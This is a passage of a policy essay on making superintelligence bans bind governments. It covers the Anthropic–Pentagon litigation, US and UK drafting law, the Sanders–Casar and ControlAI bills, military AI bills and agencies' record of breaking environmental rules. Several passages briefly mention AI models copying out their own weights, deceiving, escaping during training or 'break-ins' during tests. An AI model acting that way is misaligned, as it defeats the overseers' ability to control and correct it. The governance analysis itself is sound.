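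Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving some six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. A few days later, his department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official whose memo had justified it wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

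The two statutes led to two lawsuits. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in the spring, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it, and had denied the company due process. Nothing in the record suggested that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model once the military had it. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

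The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the designation made under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation during what it called "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised.

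Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the statute didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, while the rest of the federal government can keep using it. Contractors that depend on Claude still risk breaching their contracts, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

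On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

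Supporters of the Pentagon think the principle at stake is democratic control. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, agreed with Judge Lin that the government can't end judicial review by invoking national security. But he argued that a company embedded in military systems shouldn't keep "a private veto over lawful operations". His argument has merit, because few people would want an aircraft manufacturer to choose a country's targets, and a supplier with worse values than Anthropic's could use the same kind of leverage.

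But his argument depends on the word "lawful". A promise to act lawfully restrains a government only as far as the law does. No federal statute bans lethal autonomous weapons outright, although bills before Congress would limit some military uses of AI. The government also did more than insist on its own terms, since Judge Lin found that it had tried to make a public example of a critic.

The case is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about a state monopoly. A judge blocked the president's order to the agencies, and the agencies complied with the ruling for more than five months while the case continued. The constitutional limits held, at least against a measure that would have cost the company billions of dollars. Competition among suppliers did less to restrain the Pentagon. Hegseth could threaten to drop Anthropic because he had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement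 with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

A state project would have removed much of what made this dispute possible. Anthropic had a contract to defend and could sue when the government punished it. Government engineers who objected to a surveillance programme could resign or complain to an inspector, but they couldn't withhold the model, and secrecy rules might stop them from saying why they left. The Washington ruling could also discourage suppliers from training models to refuse certain government orders, one of the safeguards in "AI-Enabled Coups", because the Pentagon may now have grounds to call such a supplier a supply-chain risk. Refusing to help with a coup is easier to defend than refusing lawful work, but people ordering a coup would insist that their orders were lawful.

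Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. The dispute is also little evidence of how a government would behave with AI that no supplier could match, since in 2026 the government was still looking to buy models that companies sold to everyone else.

### Whether a ban itself gives governments too much power

Some critics think the ban is the bigger threat to liberty. To enforce it, officials would need to know who owns large numbers of chips, what they are using them for, and perhaps what some researchers are working on. A government could use those powers selectively. If it had already punished an AI company for criticising it, it might be tempted to rule against a critic's data centre and clear an ally's.

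Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, agrees that the state should need a very good reason to ban a technology. But it argues that one more ban would add little to state power, and points out that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. It also argues that delaying a ban could make it far more intrusive. Officials can monitor today's large collections of chips without looking into anyone's home, but if chips and algorithms keep improving, people might be able to do the same work on a laptop in ten years.

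That argument works less well for the parts of a ban that restrict research, since people can develop ideas without a data centre. Selective enforcement also remains a danger even if the ban covers only large facilities. An independent inspectorate and a right of appeal would reduce that risk, and Anthropic's success in California shows why the right of appeal matters.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky, Soares and Scher work, also worries about the power that a race could create. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) count authoritarian lock-in, meaning a tyranny that nobody can later undo, among the catastrophes that could follow from continued AI development. In one future they consider, an American national project races to superintelligence and leaves the United States dominant over the world. If superintelligence would give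 its owner as much power as Scher and colleagues expect, racing to build it would concentrate power far more than a ban that lets governments inspect data centres.

This reply will be less persuasive to people who doubt that superintelligence is coming, because they see the inspectors' powers as real and the all-powerful winner of the race as hypothetical. It also fails if the ban exempts the state, since the government would then have both the inspectors and the AI.

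## Writing the law so that it binds the state

A legislature that wants a ban to cover the government has to say so in the text. Courts in the United States and Britain presume that a general prohibition doesn't apply to the state that enacted it. A drafter who writes only "no person may develop superintelligence" may therefore exempt the army by accident.

### What silence means in court

In the United States, a statute that applies to any "person" doesn't cover federal agencies unless something in the statute shows that Congress meant to include them. The Supreme Court ruled this way, by six votes to three, in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). A company had accused the US Postal Service of using its patented method of handling undeliverable mail, and the Postal Service asked the Patent Office to review the patent under a law that let any "person" other than the owner request a review.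 The Dictionary Act, which supplies default definitions for federal statutes, defines "person" to include individuals, companies, partnerships and associations, but not the government.

The presumption is weaker when a statute forbids harmful conduct. Under a 1934 law, "no person" could intercept a telephone call and disclose what was said without the sender's permission. Federal agents tapped the phones of liquor smugglers anyway, and in *Nardone v. United States* (1937) the Supreme Court held that "no person" included federal agents. A ban on ASI is also meant to prevent harm, so its supporters would cite *Nardone*. But in 1940 President Roosevelt decided that the Court couldn't have meant its ruling to cover grave matters of national defence, and he authorised wiretaps of suspected spies. A president who wanted to build a prohibited AI system for defence could reason the same way.

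Government lawyers have found unwritten exceptions in criminal statutes as well. A federal statute makes it a crime for one American to murder another abroad, with no express exception for the government. In 2010 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, advised that the statute didn't prohibit a drone strike on Anwar al-Awlaki, an American member of al-Qaeda in Yemen. The office reasoned that Congress hadn't meant to outlaw killings justified by public authority. The public saw the memo only in 2014, after a court ordered its release.

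In Britain, a statute binds the Crown only by express words or by necessary implication. Paul Black, a prisoner with health problems, wanted the authorities to enforce the 2006 smoking ban in his state-run prison. In *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), the Supreme Court accepted that the public might well be better off if the ban covered the Crown, but held that this wasn't enough to bind it. Parliament had included no words binding the Crown in the part of the Act on smoking, although it had included them in the part on controlled drugs.

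A ban on ASI that didn't say whether it bound the state would be a harder case. If a single system could endanger everyone, a ban that left out the Ministry of Defence might fail in its purpose, and a court could treat that as a ground for holding that the ban binds the state by necessary implication. Government lawyers could reply that private companies build the leading models, so stopping them would achieve most of what Parliament wanted. Nobody can be sure which argument would win, so a legislator who cares about the answer should write it into the statute.

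### Laws that exempt the state openly

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that anyone sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because the exemption depends on purpose, it covers a defence contractor as well as a ministry, but a ministry that uses AI to assess benefit claims still has to comply. The word "exclusively" also means that if an army later lends its system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. But a model that a defence ministry trains in secret for its own use could stay outside the Act permanently, however dangerous it was.

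The Council of Europe's AI convention puts its main duties on public authorities and on companies acting for them. Governments have more freedom in how they address the risks from other private AI. Yet Article 3 excludes national defence and lets a country leave out activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention also excludes most research on systems that aren't yet available for use. A military laboratory training an ASI system would therefore be exempt both as defence and as research.

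American law on chemical weapons has a much narrower exemption. 18 U.S.C. 229 makes it a crime for any person to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, possess or use a chemical weapon. A federal agency, or someone whom the law or a proper officer has authorised, may retain, own, possess, transfer or receive one "pending destruction of the weapon". The exemption does not permit an agency to develop, produce or use one. Congress needed the exemption because the armed forces still held thousands of tons of old munitions, which they finished destroying only in July 2023. An equivalent for AI would let officials hold a seized system until they could safely delete it.

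Nuclear weapons needed a different rule, since Congress wanted the government to build them. The Atomic Energy Act forbids any person to make an atomic weapon except as the Act authorises, and defines "person" to include a "Government agency other than the Commission", meaning the Atomic Energy Commission. The Army therefore couldn't claim to be exempt if it started its own bomb project. In their summary, Sanders and Casar compare their bill's prison terms to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their drafters could also borrow the Act's definition of "person" and drop the exception for the Commission.

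The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by companies, not a ban or a law. Its first deadline, at the end of December, is for six of the companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The commitments don't stop a federal agency from training its own model.

### The British bill

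Sobel told the Commons that "no company, government or individual" knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. His bill seems meant to cover the state. Under Clause 11 of ControlAI's draft, Part 2, which bans developing, deploying or operating ASI, binds the Crown. Clause 16 does the same for Part 3, which covers the resources and research that might lead to ASI.

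Part 4 contains the penalties and the powers of enforcement, and it has no such clause.

Suppose the Ministry of Defence starts training a model in a British data centre to break into foreign networks without human help. Clause 7 makes it an offence to work intentionally on anything designed to facilitate the development of ASI. That includes work to improve certain "precursor skills", one of which is hacking into computer systems independently. Because Part 2 binds the Crown, the ministry breaks the law as soon as the work begins.

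What happens next depends on whether Part 4 applies to the ministry. Critics could argue that it must, since a prohibition that nobody can enforce is pointless. The ministry's lawyers could answer that Parliament had bound the Crown in two Parts and not in a third, much as it did in the Act that Black relied on. They could also point to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which applies its safety duties to the Crown but not its sections on enforcement notices and offences. Because Parliament has deliberately separated duties from penalties before, a court might well conclude that it had done so again.

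| Provision | If a company trains the model | If the ministry trains it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on development (clause 7) | Applies | Applies |
| Inspections (clause 25) | Obstructing an inspector can mean two years in prison | The ministry could argue that inspectors have no power over it |
| Orders to stop (clauses 26 and 29) | Disobeying can mean two years in prison | The same argument is available |
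| Maximum fine (clause 17) | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | £18 million, because a ministry has no turnover |
| Extra fine for each day the offence continues | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Nothing |
| Forfeiture | The government takes the model, and the court normally orders its destruction | The government already has the model, so only the order to destroy it matters |

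Even if all of Part 4 did apply, its fines would be very small relative to a ministry's budget. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could owe £2 billion, plus about £2.7 million for each day the breach continued. The Ministry of Defence could owe at most about 0.03% of its annual spending.

The bill also gives enforcement to the Home Secretary, who would authorise the inspections and issue the orders to stop. The Home Secretary and the defence secretary sit in the same cabinet, so a serious dispute between them would probably go to the prime minister rather than a judge. If the model belonged to MI5, the domestic intelligence service, the Home Secretary would have to act against an agency they are responsible for. Clause 31 allows the Home Secretary to pass enforcement to another public authority but doesn't require it.

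Someone would first have to find out about the project. Under clause 12 the Home Secretary can designate suppliers of computing power, which must then record who uses it and for what purpose. But the list of designated suppliers has to be published, which gives the Home Secretary a good reason to leave a secret government data centre off it. Suppliers that aren't on the list must still report any use they suspect is criminal, but if the ministry owned the data centre, it would have to report itself.

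A member of staff might speak up instead. Clause 24 requires the Home Secretary to set up protection for whistleblowers, including immunity from prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4, but the main offences are in Parts 2 and 3. The other protections come from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which doesn't cover members of the armed forces or employees of the intelligence services. A scientist who exposed a secret project could also face charges under the Official Secrets Act, which the clause doesn't mention.

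The individuals who run the project may face greater legal risk than the ministry. An individual who commits the main offence faces up to life in prison, and clause 22 extends liability to anyone partly responsible for another person's offence. To use the defence in that clause, an official would have to prove that they did not intend to take part in prohibited work, had no reasonable way of knowing about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Hardly any official who had signed off a training run could prove all three.

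However, clauses 17 and 22 are also in Part 4, and Crown immunity can protect people who act for the Crown. In *Cooper v Hawkins* (1904), a court held that a statutory speed limit didn't apply to an army driver on duty. The 1974 Act avoids this problem because its offences apply to "persons in the public service of the Crown", even though the offences don't bind the Crown itself. ControlAI's draft has no equivalent provision.

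Moving the work overseas wouldn't necessarily allow the ministry to avoid the ban. Clause 38 treats an activity as taking place in the United Kingdom if a substantial part of its technical, operational or organisational steps happens there. Engineers in London who controlled a training run in Nevada would probably commit an offence. A British officer on loan to an American project probably wouldn't, if all the work took place in the United States.

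Parliament could close the largest gap by replacing clauses 11 and 16 with one clause that makes the whole Act bind the Crown. It would also have to decide how courts should deal with a ministry that breaks the law. The Food Safety Act 1990 lets the High Court declare the Crown's conduct unlawful, but doesn't make the Crown criminally liable. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 goes further, removing the Crown's immunity from prosecution and listing the departments it covers, including the Ministry of Defence. But it exempts military operations, and a ban on ASI that copied this exemption might lose much of its effect on the armed forces.

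The wording of the bill may have changed already. These clause numbers come from a draft ControlAI wrote before Sobel introduced the bill, and the definition of ASI that Pinsent Masons quoted in September has "capability" where the draft has "capabilities". The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its general principles, on 13 November 2026. According to Mondaq, it was unlikely to progress much further without government backing.

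### The American bill

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, "no person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligence, according to Sanders and Casar's summary. After *Return Mail*, "person" alone would probably exclude federal agencies, but "entity" might include them. Congress has used "entity" that way before, in the chemical weapons statute's exemption for "a department, agency, or other entity of the United States". Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* quotes Casar as saying he wanted to make sure that "no one, anywhere" builds AI too powerful for humans to control. His statement suggests a broad reading, though judges give little weight to what sponsors tell the press.

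The bill's penalties suggest a narrower ban that doesn't cover government bodies. An entity that breaks the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which makes no sense for the Department of Energy. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that prison terms of up to 20 years would apply to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly break the law. A general in charge of a classified AI training programme doesn't make decisions for a company and isn't unaffiliated in any ordinary sense.

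The approval process also seems designed for business. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that firms would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before "public deployment". An intelligence agency might never deploy its system publicly. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, Sanders aimed his remarks at "Big Tech oligarchs". The sponsors' one-page summary and two announcements mention the federal government as a regulator, a negotiator and something a superintelligence might overthrow, but never as a builder. If the bill's definitions don't settle whether "entity" includes a federal agency, a court will have to decide.

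The uncertainty could affect ordinary government work long before anyone builds ASI. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory designs nuclear weapons, and its scientists might want an AI model that helps them. A private contractor, Triad National Security, runs the laboratory for the Department of Energy. If "entity" means companies but not agencies, the ban would apply to Triad but not to the officials who gave it the work. Triad might then argue, as the Office of Legal Counsel did about the drone strike, that public authority justified its actions.

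The ban would cover acquiring and distributing ASI as well as developing it, according to Tom's Guide. A company therefore couldn't sell such a system to the Pentagon, even if the Pentagon could lawfully build one. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence could order dangerous systems taken offline, modified or disabled. But its secretary and the defence secretary would both work for the president, who could settle any dispute between them by deciding that the law didn't apply to the military.

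Even a law that clearly covers government agencies may not allow anyone to fine them. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), Ohio sought fines over pollution from a federal uranium-processing plant. Two federal environmental laws required federal facilities to comply in the same way as everyone else. But the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly waived the government's immunity from fines for past violations. Later that year, Congress amended the hazardous waste law to allow such fines. A ban on ASI would need a similar waiver from the start if outsiders were to enforce it against agencies with fines.

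Congress can avoid relying on the word "person" by forbidding agencies to spend money on an activity. Federal officials can't lawfully ignore such a ban. Congress used one in 2003 against Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that planned to search huge quantities of personal data for signs of terrorism. But a classified annex to the same law let some of the work continue for foreign intelligence, and journalists later reported that parts of it had moved to the National Security Agency. Funding bans also tend to expire with the budget that contains them, so they suit a moratorium better than a permanent ban.

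The sponsors can clarify what they mean if they reintroduce their bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, wants the ban at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1", The Standard reports. President Trump could veto the ban, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

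### Bills on the military's use of AI

Some members of Congress are willing to name the armed forces in a bill. The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which Elissa Slotkin introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, applies only to the Department of Defense. It would bar the department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to monitor people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to kill with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

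All three are uses of AI, so the department could train a model of any size, with any abilities, and comply with Slotkin's bill as long as it didn't use the model in any of these ways. The bill opens with a declaration that the United States must "aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces. The bill is a sensible response to misuse, but a system that escapes during training can do damage before anyone decides to use it.

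The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, goes further. It would forbid the department to "develop, procure, field, or employ" an autonomous weapon system, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming attacks. The ban would cover development, but only of weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. A general-purpose model that writes code and plans operations isn't a weapon system until somebody connects it to one.

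Gillibrand's bill would also require a senior official to approve other high-risk military AI, including AI for cyberattacks, before its "operational deployment". The bill defines that phrase to exclude testing, training and experiments in a controlled environment. The break-ins of summer 2026 all happened during tests that somebody believed were controlled, so this approval would have come too late to prevent them.

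The bill's reporting rule is its most useful provision on loss of control. A contractor that supplies the department with a frontier model would have 72 hours to report any theft of the model's weights, including an attempt by the model to copy them out. It would have seven days to report other worrying behaviour that it hadn't already disclosed, such as deception or automated research towards more powerful AI. The defence secretary would then have a week to notify Congress of these incidents and of any that the department discovered itself. Congress would at least hear about a dangerous state project, although the bill wouldn't forbid one.

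The two bills differ most in who can waive their limits. Under Slotkin's bill, the defence secretary alone could lift the restriction on autonomous weapons for a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required it and that the system made no more errors than trained human operators, and would have five days to tell Congress. Under Gillibrand's bill, a weapon outside the exceptions would need a joint resolution of Congress that named the system and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years. Gillibrand's procedure has a gap, because the secretary can ask for permission to develop, buy or field a weapon, but the bill requires the resolution only before the department fields it.

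Observers disagree about how much the waivers matter. Klare, quoted in *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, called the exceptions in the two bills "very strict" because senior Pentagon officials would have to give a credible explanation, but he conceded that the department "will always find a way to get around Congress". Gonzalez, quoted in the same article, called the undefined word "appropriate" in Slotkin's bill a loophole that would probably make the law meaningless. He has a point, since the department would decide what was appropriate. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* reports that a third bill, Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, avoids the word by giving a human commander the final say over what an autonomous weapon does.

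Slotkin's bill does take one precaution worth copying. It requires other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow the Pentagon directive "dated January 25, 2023" rather than the department's current policy, so the Pentagon could not relax the law by rewriting its own directive. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June, Trump told the Pentagon to update its main policy on such weapons within 90 days, as part of a memorandum on speeding up the adoption of AI.

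### A checklist for a scope clause

A clause that binds the state can be short. It could read, "This Act applies to every department, agency, armed force and intelligence service of the state, and to anyone acting for them, as it applies to a private person. No contract, order or security classification is a defence." A drafter can test this or any other clause against the following points.

- Agencies: The definition of "person" should include public bodies by name, as the Atomic Energy Act's does. The clause should cover the whole Act, including inspections, orders to stop and penalties. Maximum fines need a basis other than turnover, such as a share of the budget of the programme that broke the law. In the United States the Act should also expressly waive the government's immunity from those fines.
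- Contractors: The ban should apply to a company whoever its customer is, and to officials who commission work that the company couldn't lawfully do for itself. It should also cover staff on loan to a foreign or joint project, if the legislature wants to stop its government from doing abroad what the law forbids at home.
- Classified work: Secrecy should change who inspects a project, not whether anyone does. The Act can require inspectors with security clearances, a confidential register of government data centres, and reports to a legislative committee that already handles secrets. ControlAI's draft would send the government's full emergency plans to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, so the same committee could receive these reports. A legislator should also check that no secret annex permits what the public text forbids.
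- Officials' liability: The offences should apply to people in public service, and the Act should rule out a defence of public authority. Junior staff need a lawful way to refuse an order and report it, with immunity that covers official secrets laws as well as the ban itself.
- Waivers: The safest number is none, because a waiver for national security would cover the projects most likely to break the ban. If the legislature insists on one, it should vote on each waiver itself, name the system concerned, require permission before development starts, and set an expiry date. An expiry date won't do much if the executive can renew the waiver alone. In 1995 President Clinton used a power to grant one-year exemptions from hazardous waste law to shield a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, from having to disclose classified information. He and his successors went on renewing it year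 after year.

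## Enforcing a ban against one's own government

Suppose a legislature passes a ban that names the defence ministry, and the ministry starts a prohibited training run anyway. If the regulator is another ministry, it answers to the same president or prime minister, who may have ordered the run. A fine would move money from one public account to another. The evidence would be classified, and the prosecutors would probably work for the executive too.

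Governments have struggled for decades to enforce pollution and workplace safety rules against themselves. Their record gives some idea of how often public bodies break the rules that bind them and what makes them stop.

### Whether public bodies break rules more often

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, the political scientists Konisky and Teodoro (2015) start from the usual theory that a company obeys a rule when obeying costs less than the penalties it risks. They think a public body makes the same comparison but faces different costs and penalties. A company can usually raise its prices to cover the cost of a filter, whereas the manager of a public power plant has to persuade politicians to pay for it. A public body also risks less by breaking the rule, because it rarely loses customers to a competitor, can hardly go out of business and may have allies who can get it an exemption.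 The regulator has less reason to punish it, because a fine takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and an agency has a better chance than a company of getting the penalty overturned.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, lost a Supreme Court case in 1978 because its Tellico Dam threatened an endangered fish. Congress then exempted the dam from the law protecting the fish, and the authority finished it.

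Konisky and Teodoro therefore expected public bodies to break rules more often than similar companies, and regulators to punish them less. They used Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. Public and private facilities do much the same work under the same rules. They also adjusted for other possible explanations, such as a facility's size, past violations, local poverty and state.

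| Measure | Public facilities compared with private ones | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance with the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely | About 1 percentage point |
| High-priority violation of the Clean Air Act | 20% more likely | About 1 percentage point |
| Health violations of the Safe Drinking Water Act | 14% more | 0.02 per utility per year |
| Monitoring violations of the Safe Drinking Water Act | 29% more | 0.18 per utility per year |
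| Any punitive measure after a Clean Air Act violation | 1% less likely | Near zero, not statistically significant |
| Fine after a Clean Air Act violation | 20% less likely | About 5 percentage points |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely | About 3 percentage points, not statistically significant |

Some of these percentages make small gaps look large. About 11% of the plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a given year, so "9% more likely" means roughly one extra facility in a hundred. The evidence on violations is fairly consistent, but the evidence that regulators go easy on public bodies is weaker because only the result on fines is statistically significant. When the researchers widened the air pollution comparison to every large type of facility in the records, public ones still did worse, but the difference could have been chance. The researchers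 attribute this to comparing facilities that had too little in common.

Teodoro and Konisky use costs and politics to explain why government agencies are less likely than private firms to comply with environmental regulations, and they don't accuse public managers of recklessness. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against drawing simplistic conclusions from this pattern. In a shorter account, *Environmental Regulation* (2015), the two suggested subsidies for compliance, stronger leadership in the agencies, different incentives for regulators, and privatisation.

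An earlier study of water systems, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec in 2008, concluded that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro reply that its results broadly match theirs once one allows for differences in method. Maura Allaire, Haowei Wu and Upmanu Lall added support in 2018. They examined 17,900 water systems over more than three decades and found that private ones were more likely to meet health standards, but they didn't compare how regulators punished public and private systems.

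None of these percentages should be applied to a secret national AI project. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and the sample included only 15 federal power plants. Many violations were things like late water tests. Regulators also knew where every plant was, and Konisky and Teodoro's theory assumes that regulators know which facilities are complying.

This explanation partly applies to a ban on ASI. A defence ministry would have little financial reason to break the ban, since cancelling a training run saves money, but it would resent giving up an advantage over a rival. The political half of the theory probably applies more strongly to the ministry than to a town's waterworks, because the ministry's allies would include the head of government.

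### How the United States dealt with federal polluters

By 1990 six federal environmental laws required federal sites to meet the same standards as everyone else, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Environmental Laws at Federal Facilities* (1990). The dispute was over who could enforce those standards. The Justice Department, which handles most of the EPA's court cases, refused to sue one part of the executive branch on behalf of another.

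The Justice Department explained why it thought the EPA could not sue the Energy Department in a letter to a House subcommittee, *Ability of the Environmental Protection Agency to Sue Another Government Agency* (1985). Federal courts decide real disputes between opponents, and the Justice Department thought that two agencies whose heads the president can dismiss aren't real opponents. It also argued that the president should settle their disputes, because the Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying out the laws. It agreed that the Energy Department had to obey the waste laws, but denied that a judge could order it to do so at the EPA's request. Scholars criticised this reasoning, and the Congressional Research Service doubted that it fitted the case law, but the EPA could hardly sue without the Justice Department's lawyers.

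In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed fining the Air Force $102,500 because, it alleged, staff at a base in Ohio hadn't adequately reported a spill of radioactive material. The Atomic Energy Act's definition of "person" covered the Air Force, so the Air Force argued instead that the commission couldn't issue a final penalty until the president had reviewed the dispute. In *Constitutionality of Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1989), the Justice Department rejected that argument but added that the president must be free to step in and that the attorney general would decide whether to collect the money. An AI ban that borrowed the Act's definition would therefore let a regulator fine government agencies, but the president might well cancel the fines.

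That left the EPA mostly with persuasion. It signed agreements with polluting agencies and hoped that states or private citizens would enforce them in court. It could also take action against the contractors that ran sites such as the nuclear weapons plants, and the Justice Department had no constitutional objection to that. But the Energy Department reimbursed its contractors for almost every fine unless they had acted in bad faith or wilfully broken the law. In January 1990 it proposed to stop reimbursing most fines.

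Congress waived the federal government's immunity from fines and orders over hazardous waste in the *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992*, a few months after the Energy Department won its Supreme Court case against Ohio. The Act required the EPA to act against federal agencies as it would against anyone else, let state inspectors in, and made the agencies pay for the EPA's inspections. An agency still had the right to consult the head of the EPA before an order became final. Officials could face criminal penalties under federal or state waste law, but not civil ones. The agencies themselves remained immune from criminal penalties.

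The share of inspected federal sites free of the most serious kind of violation rose from 44% in 1993 to 88% in 1998 and was about 90% two decades later, according to *Feds Still Improving 25 Years After Passage*, published on FedCenter, a government website for federal environmental managers. The EPA only started measuring in 1993, so there are no comparable figures from before the Act. Other changes may have helped, including the end of Cold War weapons production. Still, this is the most encouraging evidence that a government can make its own agencies obey a law they had long resisted.

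Fines can help even when they only move public money around. When Ohio fines a federal agency, the money leaves the federal budget and goes to another government, with its own voters and prosecutors. Britain has no equivalent for defence. Even in the United States, some court-ordered penalties can be paid from a standing Treasury fund for judgments against the government, so they may not reduce the budget of the agency at fault.

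In 2000 the Pentagon was still disputing the EPA's power to fine it over underground storage tanks, and the Justice Department sided with the EPA.

### When the evidence is secret

Former workers at the Air Force's site near Groom Lake, and the widow of one of them, sued the Air Force and the EPA in 1994 over the handling of hazardous waste there. The Air Force withheld almost all the evidence they asked for. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the state secrets privilege covered even whether the site had any hazardous waste. The court reasoned that an enemy could combine many harmless facts to learn something important. Without that evidence the workers couldn't begin to prove their case, and they lost. The same team of Justice Department lawyers represented both the Air Force and its regulator, the EPA, and the workers failed to get them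 disqualified.

The workers' lawsuit did get the site inspected. EPA staff spent about three months on the inspection and gave their classified report to Nevada officials with security clearances. So cleared inspectors can enter a secret base, and cleared officials from another government can read what they find. The workers never saw the report. In *Kasza v. Whitman*, a later ruling in the same case, Judge Harlington Wood urged the government to release anything that might help with the workers' medical treatment.

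An engineer who sued over a secret AI project would face the same problem, because a court can treat the existence of a training run as a secret, just as it can the existence of waste.

### Censure in Britain

Nobody can prosecute the Crown under the Health and Safety at Work Act. Instead, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) issues a "Crown censure" when its evidence would give a realistic prospect of convicting an ordinary employer. Once confirmed at a hearing, the censure is a public reprimand with no fine. Inspectors can also serve a notice requiring a Crown body to stop dangerous work, but HSE's *Enforcement against Crown bodies* explains that they can't prosecute a body that ignores one.

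Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treated a ministry and a company differently after the same fatal accident. On 14 June 2017 a gun exploded on a Challenger 2 tank at Castlemartin Range in Wales, killing Corporals Darren Neilson and Matthew Hatfield. HSE authorised a censure of the Ministry of Defence and a criminal charge against Rheinmetall BAE Systems Land, the contractor responsible for the document setting out why the tank and gun were safe. Neither decision is a finding of guilt. HSE Network's *MoD Censured, Contractor Prosecuted Over Fatal Tank Blast* (2026) reported the decisions in July, nine years after the explosion.

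The HSE list of censures had reached 46 by October 2024, and nine of the latest 13 went to the Ministry of Defence or its services. The UK Parliament's *health and safety legislation breaches* lists earlier censures of government laboratories, including the defence research site at Porton Down in 1999. The ministry employs many people in dangerous jobs, so the count alone doesn't prove that it ignores censures. But it has little to fear from a censure, and one issued nine years after an AI system escaped would be useless.

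### Inspectors and judges

If a regulator and the government body it inspects answer to the same superior, the obvious solution is a regulator whom the executive can't dismiss, with security-cleared inspectors who may enter any data centre without notice. Britain already gives protection from dismissal to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending and can't be removed without a vote of both Houses of Parliament. ControlAI's draft gives enforcement to the Home Secretary, so Parliament would have to rewrite that part to make the regulator independent.

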